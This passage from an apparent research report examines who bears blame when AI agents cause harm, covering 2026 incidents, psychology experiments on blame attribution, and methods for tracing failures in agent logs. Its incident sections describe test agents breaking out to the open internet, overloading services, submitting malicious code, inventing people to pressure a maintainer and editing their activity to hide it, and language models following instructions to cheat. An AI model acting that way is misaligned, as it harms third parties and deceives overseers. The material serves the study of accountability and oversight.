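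OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report. METR states that, except in cases it marks in the text, these removals took out nothing important to its conclusions. The agreed scope restricted the report more, because it excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate and how well the company had responded. METR could therefore identify the agent that had handed out many of the assignments on the message board, but not the people who had let the tests continue. Identifying that agent does little to settle who was responsible, because it was one of more than a thousand runs of the same model.

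OpenAI is the only source for the human decisions. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. According to OpenAI's technical account, a security alert on 27 June led responders to an ExploitGym run whose agents were communicating in the same way, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents overloaded an internal service until it failed. The security team repaired it, and the tests resumed on 7 July, a day before agents set up the board they used for the attack.

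The leaders who handled the July outage did not understand what the message board meant, although colleagues had come across it twice. This is the problem of many hands inside a single firm. Thompson's point about executives applies here, because any competent manager should expect that a warning may not reach the person who can stop a test. OpenAI also had software that checks chains of thought for signs of misconduct, but was not running it on these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

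OpenAI published its two accounts on 26 August. The technical report says some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the blog post says they "should have". The blog post's wording admits a fault rather than just a missed opportunity, but neither account names anyone who ought to have acted. California sued OpenAI over the attack in November 2026, so a court may examine the decisions that METR had to leave aside.

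Modal, a cloud company, also briefly drew blame. The agents had launched part of the attack from its computers, and Hugging Face's first account could be read to mean that they had hacked Modal itself. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face later changed its post to clarify that they had not. One of Modal's customers had left an application unsecured.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test

OpenAI had built the models, set up the test and run it. In a similar incident the same month, different organisations built the models and ran the test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, had agents try to break into a simulated network in 122 runs using seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations on the open internet. In the most serious case, an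 agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, ended the runs within an hour of the alert and then reviewed the transcripts. AISI was therefore investigating a failure it had helped cause. It had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking, and it had no monitoring designed to watch the test live. It was frank about its part and planned an outside review by METR. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear to have no permitted solution. That mistake can't fully explain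 the agent's behaviour, because the agent behaved the same way in other runs with correct instructions.

AISI had also not told the agents what they must not do online, a factor that Pinsent Masons highlights from the technical report. Such instructions had reportedly not seemed necessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to make them behave well. AISI was therefore relying on the developer's training to keep the agents within bounds, while the developer was presumably relying on AISI to contain a model that was running without its usual safeguards. Both had some reason for this trust, but neither the training nor the containment was enough.

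Comparing the run counts is a rough way to separate the two contributions. Mythos 5 had 9 bad runs out of 43, GPT-5.6 Sol had one out of 35, and the other five models had none in 44. AISI tested them in the same exercise, so the choice of model probably mattered. But Mythos 5 stayed within bounds in its other 34 runs, and most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent. Some agents also found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind, so the runs were not independent.

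People described the incident in ways that pointed to different culprits. Willison (2026) wrote that it was AISI "who accidentally attacked other companies". The Record made the agent the subject of its sentence and added that it had acted "all without human instruction". Both are accurate, because AISI was running the agent that carried out the attack and nobody ordered it to attack. Anthropic's first statement, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), called for a broader conversation about how to evaluate capable agents safely, which shifted attention from the model to the testing.

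In August, AISI could not say whether the agent knew its targets were real. If the agent thought they were part of the simulation, more of the fault would lie with the set-up. If it knew they were real people, more would lie with the developer's training, since nobody had instructed the agent to deceive anyone. AISI would be partly at fault either way, because it had given the model an open internet connection and no live supervision.

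### Where the arguments moved

People argued less about what an agent had done when the public record was better. Outsiders cannot see AWS's report, so they cannot even tell whether there was a second incident. Hardly anyone disputes what the agents did in the two July tests, but it is still unresolved which earlier choice mattered most: training that reinforced cheating, impossible tasks, the decision to resume testing, or the lack of monitoring.

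Transcripts of the agents' work cannot settle this, partly because several of these choices were omissions, and a transcript does not record that nobody switched on a monitor. The evidence for that would be in staff messages, approval records and the memories of whoever was on call, and OpenAI's agreement with METR excluded questions about OpenAI's response.

The organisations' explanations differed much more than their fixes. Replit isolated live databases, Amazon added a second reviewer, OpenAI extended its monitoring, and AISI began restricting internet access and building live supervision. All four placed more limits on what agents can do or had people watch them more closely, including the one that had insisted the problem was not AI. These changes show where the organisations thought they had control, which is one of the conditions for blame, but they do not prove that each had been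 negligent.

### What four publicised cases cannot show

These incidents reached the public by unusual routes. Lemkin posted about his in real time, the *Financial Times* had sources close to Amazon, Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI knew of its own role, and AISI exists to find and report such behaviour. An agent that quietly corrupts a small firm's accounts may attract no attention. The Decoder noted in July that METR had documented dozens of further incidents across the major AI companies and wanted companies to log them systematically.

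Four cases are too few to show how often agents cause harm, or whether companies more often accept the blame, as Replit did, or deny that the AI was at fault, as Amazon did. The two July incidents are also a poor guide to ordinary use, because both happened in hacking tests with safeguards switched off. When OpenAI later repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some comparisons. Public incident databases are not yet reliable enough to show how common these outcomes are. The OECD's AI-generated entries, for example, contain errors.

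Estimating how often incidents occur requires knowing how many runs went well. In a separate set of cyber tests, AISI found that every model it examined tried to cheat some of the time, and that more capable models did not cheat more often. Anthropic searched its own transcripts after discovering four incidents in which Claude had reached real systems during tests. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for a second review by Claude, which found the same four incidents and no others as severe. All four came from tests built by one outside partner. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had put it online. The search covers far more runs than any single investigation could, but it relies on Claude to recognise misconduct by Claude.

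## Whom people blame: experiments on AI agency, 2025 to 2026

The people who assigned blame for these incidents had different information, and some had a reputation to protect. Psychologists can avoid both problems by giving uninvolved people the same invented story and asking who is at fault. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five studies that did this. The answers show whom people blame rather than who deserves blame, but Carro and Lagnado point out that legal decisions about causation often rest on the same common-sense judgments.

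### A user asks for money and an AI hacks a bank

In the basic story, Henry Brown, an ordinary user of a popular AI system, asks it to "generate money quickly". The system decides by itself to hack into accounts at Zonda National Bank, and the bank and its customers lose millions of dollars. Online participants from the UK and the US rated Henry and the AI from 0 to 100 on how far each had caused the loss and could have foreseen it, and on how much blame each deserved. They also rated how likely the loss would have been without each one's contribution. The scales were separate, so a participant could give both Henry and the AI 100.

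In Study 1, 50 people rated the AI higher than Henry on average, both for causing the loss (80.4 versus 42.2) and for blame (78.4 versus 45). Of the explanations they gave for their ratings, 26% mentioned intent or foresight, 20% autonomy, and 18% the breaking of a norm.

Study 2 varied how much the AI decided, with about 160 people divided among three versions. When Henry explicitly told the AI to hack the bank, the order reversed, and participants rated him 82 for causing the loss and the AI 62.2. When he asked only for money, they rated the AI 79.5 and him 50.9. In the third version, he asked for nothing and only mentioned that he wanted funds for a political campaign, and the AI began to seek money and influence for itself. Participants rated the AI 78.1 and Henry 48, and none of the measures differed significantly from the second version.

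People therefore seem to shift blame to the AI once it chooses the means, and to shift little more when it also chooses the goal. But the third result is odd, because Henry's blame score was 49 out of 100 although he had asked for nothing, about the same as when he had asked for money. Some participants may give a middling score to anyone who appears in the story. The wording also pushed participants toward an answer, since Henry was "a malicious user" in the first version, while in the second the AI "took the initiative" and decided "autonomously".

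### The same act by a human and a machine

In Study 3, 160 new participants read stories with the roles reversed. The AI told Henry either to hack the bank or just to generate money quickly, and he broke into the accounts himself. Together with Study 2, this gives average blame ratings for a human and an AI in the same four roles:

| Role | Blame if human | Blame if AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered the hack | 87 | 57 |
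| Carried out an order to hack | 87 | 47 |
| Asked only for money | 50 | 26 |
| Chose to hack and did it | 94 | 74 |

The human got more blame than the AI in every role. The gap was widest for following an order (40 points) and narrowest for choosing to hack (20 points). Carro and Lagnado suggest that people think a human can refuse an order but an AI has to follow it. The direction of these gaps is more reliable than their size, because the two studies recruited separate groups, with average ages of 38 and 45, and the story described the AI that ordered the hack as "rogue".

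### Adding a developer and splitting the AI

Study 4 added the AI's developer. In the version where Henry ordered the hack, the developer had found in testing that the AI could suggest attacks on banks, and had released it anyway to beat competitors. Participants rated Henry's blame at 88, the developer's at 78 and the AI's at 49. In the version where Henry asked only for money, the developer had not tested the system properly, and Henry had gone grocery shopping instead of watching it. Participants rated the developer's blame at 82, the AI's at 68 and Henry's at 36.

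Henry's blame rating was 13 points lower in that second version than in Study 2, even though the new story gave him an extra fault. The AI's rating did not change significantly. This suggests that a careless developer takes blame away from the user but not from the AI. The evidence is weak, because the drop was barely statistically significant and the new story also left out Henry's political campaign.

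Participants thought a developer that had skipped the tests was less able to foresee the harm than one that had ignored the test results (rated 62 versus 81), but they blamed it no less. This matches the provenance paper's rule that a company should gain nothing by keeping itself ignorant.

Carro and Lagnado conclude that their results run counter to the responsibility gap, because people still held humans responsible for what an autonomous AI did. But Matthias asked whether anyone deserves blame, and the developer had plainly been careless in both versions of the story. A better test would use a story in which everyone took reasonable care.

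Study 5 split the AI into a language model, which worked out the steps, and an "agentic tool", which carried them out. When Henry ordered the hack, he got a blame rating of 93 and the two components got just under 50 each. When he asked only for money, the tool got 79, the language model 70 and Henry 28, so people blamed the component that acted slightly more than the one that directed it. In real agents, the language model usually makes the choices and the tools are often ordinary software. The same intuition could therefore lead people to blame a company like the transfer service in the refund run, which only carried out a valid payment order.

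Henry's score of 28 was also 22 points lower than in Study 2, although the request was the same. Describing the system in more detail apparently made the user seem less guilty. A company that explains an incident by describing its system's architecture may have the same effect.

### Why experiments disagree

Earlier experiments had produced mixed results. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* describes research in which almost 5,000 people blamed the human driver more than the car when both had made mistakes. Franklin and colleagues found in 2021 that people blamed automated cars more than human drivers. *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm*, by McManus, Mesick and Rutchick, found that people blamed mere users of autonomous vehicles less than they blamed drivers, and shifted blame elsewhere as the human became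 less involved.

Findings on robots and medical AI were also inconsistent. According to Carro and Lagnado's review, people in a 2015 experiment blamed robots more than humans for refusing to make a utilitarian choice in a moral dilemma, but those in a 2021 experiment blamed a robot less than a human or a corporation for the same decision. Qiao, Belkin and Lagnado, in *Cause and Blame Attribution to AI and Human Agents*, asked 298 people about AI and human therapists and got similar ratings for both.

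Participants' beliefs about who had a choice probably explain some of the disagreement. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like the opposite of Study 1. In four experiments with 1,801 people, a bank employee processed loans with either an AI system or a colleague, and an investigation blamed the team for a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, without saying which member had made it. Participants divided the responsibility on a slider, and gave the employee 7 to 14 more points out of 100 when the partner was an AI. They did so even when they imagined being the employee.

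Participants also thought the employee had more autonomy than the AI, which statistically accounted for a little under half of the effect in the experiment that measured perceived autonomy. The two results are therefore compatible. People blame the AI when they learn that it chose the harmful means, but when they aren't told who chose, they assume the human had more freedom to choose.

In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) ran three studies with 628 people in which a human and a machine each acted independently. Participants blamed whichever one had broken a norm, and it made no difference whether that was the human or the machine. This result is harder to reconcile with the role-swap experiment, where the human always got more blame, unless participants saw the hacking AI as less independent than these machines.

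*In the loop, out of sync* (2026) tested human supervision more directly, using a scenario in which a hospital's AI system wrongly gives a patient low priority and the patient dies. Participants rated the nurse's responsibility very similarly whether the nurse had to approve each decision or only step in when necessary, although regulators and scholars pay much attention to this distinction. The ratings were very different when the system ran without human control.

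A second experiment varied whether the system responded to the reasons people considered decisive and whether someone understood its abilities and limits. These changes affected how participants rated the hospital's board and IT staff, but not how they rated the nurse. Bad design therefore increased the blame on the board and IT staff without reducing the blame on the nurse, who was closest to the patient, much as Elish's concept of the moral crumple zone would predict. The AI's rating hardly changed in either experiment.

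### What this means for the three kinds of AI

None of these experiments compared traditional, generative and agentic AI directly, but who chose the means is a rough guide to who gets blamed. Traditional AI resembles the case where Henry gave an explicit order, because people set the consequences beforehand, so most of the blame should stay with them. Generative AI resembles the role swap, where Henry acted on the AI's words and was rated 87 or more for blame in both versions. Agentic AI resembles the case where Henry asked the AI only for money. When a system chooses the means like this, blame shifts from the user to the AI and its developer.

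This partly contradicts the common account, since participants did not find agents' actions especially hard to attribute. But the story removed the main difficulty, because at the start investigators had already confirmed what happened, including what the AI had decided by itself. Real investigators may have no such record, and people may then assume that the human was in charge, as they did with the loan team.

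All five of Carro and Lagnado's studies also used the same spectacular crime. The participants came from online panels in two rich countries and judged strangers in a story, with nothing at stake. Henry used the AI without a separate deployer, so the ratings don't show how people would divide blame between a shop and the developer of the model it uses. A rating of 74 for the AI also has no consequences for anyone, because an AI can neither pay nor suffer punishment, and because participants who blamed the AI on its own scale did not have to blame anyone else less.

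### When the AI cannot take the blame

In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four invented cases. The participants had to divide 100% of the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. In one case, an AI deleted business data without checking with anyone, and the victim had ignored emails recommending backups. About 36% of the participants gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. Those who saw everyday AI systems as able to plan or feel were at most slightly more likely to do so.

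The participants then learned that an AI is not a legal person and had to divide the fault again without it. Three of them had started with the same division in a case about a leaked manuscript: 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. The first moved all of the AI's 15% to the deployer. The second raised everyone's share in proportion, to 12% for the victim, 47% for the deployer and 41% for the user. The third cut the deployer's share to 30% and raised the victim's to 25% and the user's to 45%.

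In 71 of the 97 divisions that gave the AI some of the fault, part of its share went to the victim or the user when the AI was excluded. This is partly because scaling up the remaining shares increases all of them. But in 26 of the 95 divisions where the comparison was possible, the victim or the user got more than scaling would have given them. The experiment had no group that divided the fault twice with the AI included, so some people may have changed their minds for other reasons. Even so, blaming the AI can hurt the victim, whose compensation usually shrinks as their share of the fault grows.

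### Whether people cheat more through an AI

Vague instructions may lower a user's blame, which gives people a reason to be vague. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested how people instruct machines when cheating pays. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported. When they reported the rolls themselves, about 95% were honest. The others passed the reporting to a simple program, and honesty depended on how they instructed it:

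- About 75% were honest when they had to write a rule for each number.
- About 50% were honest when they chose example data to train the program.
- About 15% were honest when they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

A second experiment, in which people could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results. The three methods roughly match rule-based systems, predictive models and agents that receive a goal. The figure for the dial exaggerates the contrast, because only one of its seven settings counted as honest, so random choices would have been honest about 14% of the time. The main findings still held in a check that measured the amount of cheating instead.

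In later experiments, people wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human or a language model. About a quarter of the instructions in the die task asked for cheating, by the writers' own classification, with no clear difference between the two recipients. In a similar task about declaring income for tax, people asked for slightly more cheating from the machine. The language models obeyed instructions to cheat fully about 60% of the time in the tax task and 95% in the die task, while human helpers obeyed about 25% to 40% of the time, even though they lost money by refusing. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, so current ones may refuse more often. A specific ban on misreporting, placed at the end of the user's instructions, reduced cheating the most.

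People may also use an AI to feel less responsible. In Tontrup and Sprigman's *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, participants divided 10 dollars between themselves and a stranger, and could have ChatGPT handle the transfer if they accepted a long delay. About 35% did, and they gave the stranger significantly less. Participants chose whether to use the AI, so it may not have caused the lower payments. However, a preference for the AI among selfish people is an unlikely explanation, because the more generous types chose it more often. Participants who attributed more responsibility to the AI were also more likely to use it.

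Observers who can see an unethical instruction seem as likely to report it when it is given to an AI as when it is given to a human. Purcell, Köbis and colleagues (2026), in *Whistleblowers can contain the unethical externalities of human-AI delegation*, had 600 people tell a human or an AI how strongly to put profit before accuracy, at a charity's expense. Participants made more unethical requests to the AI. Another 300 people could then pay to report a request, which cancelled the gain and gave the money to the charity. They reported worse requests more often, regardless of whether a human or an AI had received them. In this experiment, the reports fully offset the extra harm from delegating to AI. Outside the laboratory, third parties who are harmed rarely see what the user asked for.

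## Finding the step that caused a failure: tests on agent logs, 2025 to 2026

Outside such experiments, investigators have to work out what an AI did from a log, which may hold more than a hundred steps by several agents. Engineers use the term failure attribution for identifying, from the log, which agent and which step caused a task to fail. They do this mainly to repair their systems, but anyone who wants to divide the loss in the refund run needs the same information. Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed this new field in *Beyond Individual Intelligence* and found no earlier survey that covered it systematically.

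### Which step counts

Most tests use Who&When, which Zhang and colleagues released in 2025. It contains 184 failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. Of these logs, 126 come from systems assembled by software and 58 from systems built by hand. The logs from hand-built systems are much longer, averaging 51.6 steps against 8.7, according to *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026). In each log, experts marked one agent as responsible and one step as the decisive error. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) restates the definition of a decisive error as one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, with the earlier steps unchanged and the later ones adjusting to the correction. If several errors qualify, the earliest counts.

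Agent-level accuracy is the share of logs for which a method identifies the same agent as the experts did, and step-level accuracy is the share for which it identifies the same step. Agent-level accuracy is usually higher because a method can identify the wrong step but still get the agent right.

In the refund run, the decisive error is the sub-agent's report that the customer's new account was verified. Correcting that report would have saved the 80 euros. The support agent could also have saved the money by asking the customer, but its failure to ask came later.

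Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a different rule in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*. They look for the earliest point at which failure became inevitable, and if a later component had the job of catching a mistake and missed it, they attribute the failure to that component. If the shop had told its support agent to confirm every changed account, they would attribute the failure to the support agent and count the sub-agent's false report as a mistake the system could still have recovered from. A label that looks technical therefore depends on a judgement about each component's duties.

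*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) instead marks the origin of a failure, the earliest step at which the run went off course in a way that led to the failure. The origin can come before the decisive error, and it isn't always someone's choice. Only 40 of the origins in 95 failed runs were decisions.

### How accurate the methods are

The first methods used a language model to identify the agent and step that caused a failure. The model could read the whole log at once, go through it step by step until it found the error, or repeatedly halve the log to narrow the search. Chen and colleagues report that, when given the whole log at once, the model named the right agent in 51.1% to 54.3% of Who&When's cases but the right step in only 12.5% to 13.5%.

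Those step scores are out of date. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked recent models the same question with a plain prompt. The best model found the right step in 52.4% of logs from automatically assembled systems and 39.3% of logs from hand-built systems. The second figure is uncertain because the test seems to have been small. All the percentages for hand-built systems are multiples of 1/28, which implies that the test used 28 logs and that the best model led the next two by only one log.

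Guo and colleagues look more closely at how information passes between steps. In one of their examples, a program correctly reports that Braintree and Honolulu are the US presidents' birthplaces that lie farthest apart. The next agent misreads this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the wrong answer travels on to the end. Knowing that the final answer depends on the program's output would not reveal who went wrong. Their method, BLADE, therefore works in three stages:

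1. A model estimates which earlier steps each step relied on.
2. It examines the most likely hand-offs and judges whether the receiving agent used its source faithfully, introduced an error, passed one on or repaired one.
3. It reads the whole log again with these findings and picks the decisive step. It may pick any step, including one it never examined.

Most of the benefit comes from the second stage, which adds the findings about hand-offs. In tests by Guo and colleagues, adding them raised step-level accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points on all four sets of logs, while a map of dependencies alone had mixed effects. The distinction also fits the refund run, where the sub-agent introduced the error by treating a sentence in an email as a confirmation, and the support agent passed it on.

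Guo and colleagues used logs from both Who&When and *Who&When Pro* (2026), a collection of 12,326 failed runs with planted errors. *Who&When Pro* replays the beginning of a successful run exactly, inserts one error and lets the run continue, so the step that caused the failure is known without annotators. The table gives BLADE's scores and the best step scores from plain prompting.

| Logs | Method | Right agent | Right step |
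|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, automatically assembled | GPT-5.6 Terra, plain prompt | 65.1% | 52.4% |
| Who&When, automatically assembled | BLADE | 66.7% | 54.0% |
| Who&When, hand-built | Claude Opus 4.8, plain prompt | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Who&When, hand-built | BLADE | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| Planted errors, Magentic-One (a lead agent directs specialists) | BLADE | 84.0% | 80.9% |
| Planted errors, DyLAN (agents debate) | BLADE | 59.2% | 56.6% |
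| Planted errors, MetaGPT (agents work in a pipeline) | BLADE | 65.4% | 65.4% |

BLADE averages 66.8% for identifying the agent at fault and 57.6% for identifying the step, over its five sets. It used a different model from the prompted methods and was tested on all of Who&When's logs, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Still, on the long hand-built logs, a strong general model with a plain prompt did better than a specialised method on another model.

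The gap between 31.0% and 80.9% is striking because the hand-built Who&When logs also come from Magentic-One. Run length explains part of it, since BLADE's score falls to 56.1% on planted-error runs with more than seven agent steps. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than the ones agents make by themselves. In 636 of 811 Magentic-One runs, a leftover record revealed the planted step, so Guo and colleagues deleted it before testing. A high score on planted errors is therefore weak evidence that a method would find the cause of a real incident.

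Other gains have been modest. *AgenTracer* trained a small model on replayed and deliberately damaged runs, and it beat much larger 2025 models by up to 18.18% on Who&When. Luo and colleagues' method starts from the final result and works backwards through the hand-offs, so the model reads only the relevant steps in detail. In their main tests, it beat the most accurate competing method by only 2 to 3 points but used 66% to 90% fewer tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). That reduction matters for LongRCA, a newer collection of 1,140 logs that average 156 steps.

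### What the log leaves out

Who&When's logs contain each agent's output but often not its input. Chen and colleagues judge that this makes reliable attribution impossible in at least 21% of the cases. They collected 220 failed runs of three systems and kept each agent's complete input, the system's settings and the tool results.

With the full record, the paper's best method for reading logs named the right agent in 66% of cases and the right step in 30%. With only the agents' outputs, those figures were 54% and 17%. (The "up to 76%" improvement in the paper's summary is the relative gain from 17% to 30%.) Removing only the inputs cut the step score to 19%, and removing only the description of the system cut it to 23%. When the method could also rerun the system from a suspected step, the step score rose by another three points and the agent score barely changed.

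The models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, so current models would probably score higher on every test. But no model can recover an input that nobody stored, such as the thief's email if the shop had not kept it.

Early errors were especially hard to find in the Magentic-One logs. The method located 52% of the decisive steps in the last third of a run but only 8% of those in the first third. A bad plan may look harmless until a step that depends on it fails much later.

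### When the annotators disagree

All these scores treat one step as the right answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) questions this. Three experts independently went through 289 logs and marked every step that had helped cause the failure. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three agreed on only 16.2%. Two agreed on 27.8%, and a single expert marked the remaining 56.1%.

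Many of the disagreements came from different ideas of what the agents should have done. If one expert thinks a team of agents should have searched the web first and another is happy for it to begin by writing code, they will find fault with different steps even though both have read the log correctly.

In and colleagues conclude that earlier tests made models look worse than they are, because a model lost points for naming a step that a reasonable expert might also have chosen. They ran each model three times, ranked the steps by how often it named them, and scored how closely this ranking matched the experts' on a scale from 0 to 1. On hand-built systems the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.44, against 0.13 for random guesses. On automatically assembled systems it scored 0.79, against 0.31 for random guesses.

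The criticism is fair, but the figures probably exaggerate how ambiguous the decisive step is. The experts could mark any number of steps, so two of them could agree on the main error but differ over minor ones. When Chen and colleagues' annotators each had to choose a single step, their first-round agreement was 0.64, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and they settled the doubtful cases by discussion. The 0.44 figure is well above guessing but far from the experts' ranking.

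The disagreement matters more for responsibility than the scores do. Two companies in a dispute could each hire a competent expert, and the experts could name different steps even if both were careful. Someone would first have to decide what the agents should have done.

### Whether models know more than they answer

Zheng and colleagues suspected that small models fail at this task for another reason: the faulty step is detectable in their internal activity but missing from their answers. They tested seven open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. As each model processed a log, they recorded its internal activity at the end of every step. They then trained a probe, a very simple classifier, to pick out the faulty step from these recordings.

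The probes did far better than the models' own answers. On logs from automatically assembled systems, the largest model, Qwen 7B, named the right step 14.3% of the time with the best prompt, while a probe on its internal activity found it 47.6% of the time. Zheng and colleagues also changed the model's processing to give the parts that seemed to locate the error more influence over the parts that wrote the answer, which raised Qwen 7B's own score to 30.2%.

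They call this a "knows-but-won't-say gap", which overstates the evidence. The probe had trained on labelled failures from the same benchmark, and the prompted model had not. The probe may have learned partly where errors tend to occur in such logs, which an investigator could not rely on elsewhere. The improvement in the model's own answers is better evidence that some of the information was in the model, although that method also used labelled examples to choose which parts to connect. The practical value is limited for now, because recent large models with a plain prompt score a few points higher on these logs than any of the probes.

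### Rerunning instead of reading

A model that reads a finished log can only guess what would have happened if one step had gone differently. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that nobody should blame an agent's failure on something in its history without testing that claim. Investigators should restore the agent and its surroundings to an earlier moment, change only the item in question and let the run continue. To test the shop's note that refunds under 100 euros need no confirmation, they would restore the moment before the support agent decided, delete the note and see whether the agent now asks the customer.

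Restoring the earlier moment exactly is hard. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment whose tools failed at random, and restored each one several times. The restored copies of each state always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states lacked the current position in the sequence of random numbers that determined which tool calls failed. Once the researchers saved that too, all 24 matched the original run.

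An investigator who compared the copies only with one another would have trusted them. Checking the final results would not have exposed the problem either, because they also matched. The test used a fixed script in place of the language model, so it does not show how much such mismatches would change a real agent's behaviour.

### A chain of four steps

Even with a perfect rerun, one must choose what happens after the changed step. The provenance paper's formula for a party's contribution had the same problem, because its result depended on what one compared the actual run with. Mahale (2026) works through this choice in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, using an example small enough to calculate by hand.

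The chain has four steps, each of which comes out as 0 or 1. The first is a coin flip that nothing else uses. The second, *a*₁, is a retrieval, also a coin flip, whose result matters. The third is another unused coin flip. The fourth, *a*₃, is a tool call that copies the retrieval's result with probability 0.9 and does the opposite with probability 0.1. The outcome is

*y* = 0.5*a*₁ + 0.5*a*₃,

so half of it comes directly from the retrieval and half comes from the tool call. In the run under investigation, the steps came out as 0, 1, 1 and 1, which makes *y* equal to 1.

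To measure a step's effect, Mahale draws its action again under the same probabilities. Deleting the step would be simpler, but it could push the system into behaviour it would never otherwise show. The three measures differ only in how they treat the later steps. In the formulas, E is the average over many reruns and *y* is the outcome of the actual run:

- Marginal total effect: TE_marg(*k*) = E[*Y* | redraw step *k*; later steps draw afresh] − *y*
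- Total effect with common random numbers: TE_crn(*k*) = E[*Y* | redraw step *k*; later steps reuse their original random numbers] − *y*
- Direct effect: DE(*k*) = E[*Y* | redraw step *k*; later steps repeat their original actions] − *y*

With common random numbers, later steps can react to the change but keep the same random draws, whereas the direct effect is measured without letting them react. The difference TE_crn − DE is therefore the part of a step's influence that comes from changing what later steps do.

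| Step | TE_marg | TE_crn | DE |
|---|---|---|---|
| First unused step | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| Second unused step | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The marginal measure gives the first unused step the same score as the retrieval that decided the outcome. Redrawing the unused step changes nothing by itself, but the retrieval comes later, so it is redrawn too. The retrieval then comes out as 0 half the time, which lowers the average outcome from 1 to 0.5, and that drop is counted in the unused step's score. The second unused step ties with the tool call for the same reason. Mahale proves that both pairs tie on every possible run of this chain, so more reruns would not separate them.

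Common random numbers remove this error. If an investigator redraws the first step but keeps the retrieval's original random draw, the retrieval comes out as 1 again and the effect is zero. If the investigator redraws the retrieval, the tool call still copies it, so the average outcome is 0.5 and the effect is −0.50. To measure the direct effect, the investigator redraws the retrieval but holds the tool call at 1. The average outcome is then 0.75, so the direct effect is −0.25 and the other −0.25 comes through the tool call.

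### Why a zero proves little

With common random numbers, an unused step always scores zero, but a step that mattered can also score zero. In the one run in ten where the tool call does the opposite of the retrieval, *y* is 0.5 whether the retrieval returns 1 and the tool call produces 0, or the retrieval returns 0 and the tool call produces 1. The retrieval's direct effect has a size of 0.25, but its effect through the tool call cancels this exactly, so its total effect is zero.

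The two influences cancel exactly only because each has a weight of 0.5. Mahale tried five other weights and found no exact zeros. Exact cancellation will seldom occur in real systems, but partial cancellation could still make an important step look minor.

A measure can also be zero because the test changed nothing. If the tool call always copies the retrieval, redrawing it returns the same action every time, and all three measures are zero. Many programs in an agent's chain behave this way, such as a payment service that executes whatever order it receives. An investigator therefore also has to check how often the redrawn action differed from the original.

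Effects are hard to express as shares when a step influences the outcome in opposite directions. Mahale gives the example of a retrieval that supports approving an application but also leads a later check to raise a flag. In a version of the chain with opposing effects, the total effect is +0.30 and the direct effect is −0.10, so the effect through the later step is +0.40, or 133% of the total, which would be of little use to a court.

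### Two rules, two answers

Mahale then compared two rules for choosing the step to report. One picks the step with the largest total effect under common random numbers. The other, from earlier work by Jaineet Shah, picks the latest step whose total effect is clearly different from zero. In 60 runs of the chain, Shah's rule picked the tool call every time, while the largest-effect rule picked the retrieval in 52. The remaining eight must be runs in which the tool call did the opposite of the retrieval, because the retrieval's effect disappears only in that case.

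Neither rule made a mistake in the 52 runs. Shah's rule picks the step at which the outcome was settled, which was the tool call. The largest-effect rule picks the step whose own result made the difference, which was the retrieval. In the refund run, Shah's rule would probably pick the payment order, and the largest-effect rule would probably pick the sub-agent's false report. If an expert tells a court that a step "caused" the loss, the court would have to ask which of these two meanings the expert intends.

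The chain is an invented example, as Mahale says. A planned experiment to test whether ordinary logs show which steps had an effect never took place, because no suitable live system was available. But if two sensible rules disagree this often on four steps, they may not agree on a log with 156 steps either.

### What a record would have to contain

From these measures Mahale derives twelve requirements for a record. The main ones are:

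- The order of the steps, the type of each, and which earlier output each one used.
- Every step's full input and output, or a digital fingerprint of them with the content kept elsewhere.
- A fixed rule for judging the outcome that does not itself rely on a language model.
- The source of each random choice, tied to the run and the step so that a rerun can reuse it.
- The probabilities the model assigned to its options when it chose.
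- The exact version of the model, software and hardware.
- What each tool read from the outside world and when, and whether anyone can safely run the tool again.
- A common identifier if several companies hold parts of the record.

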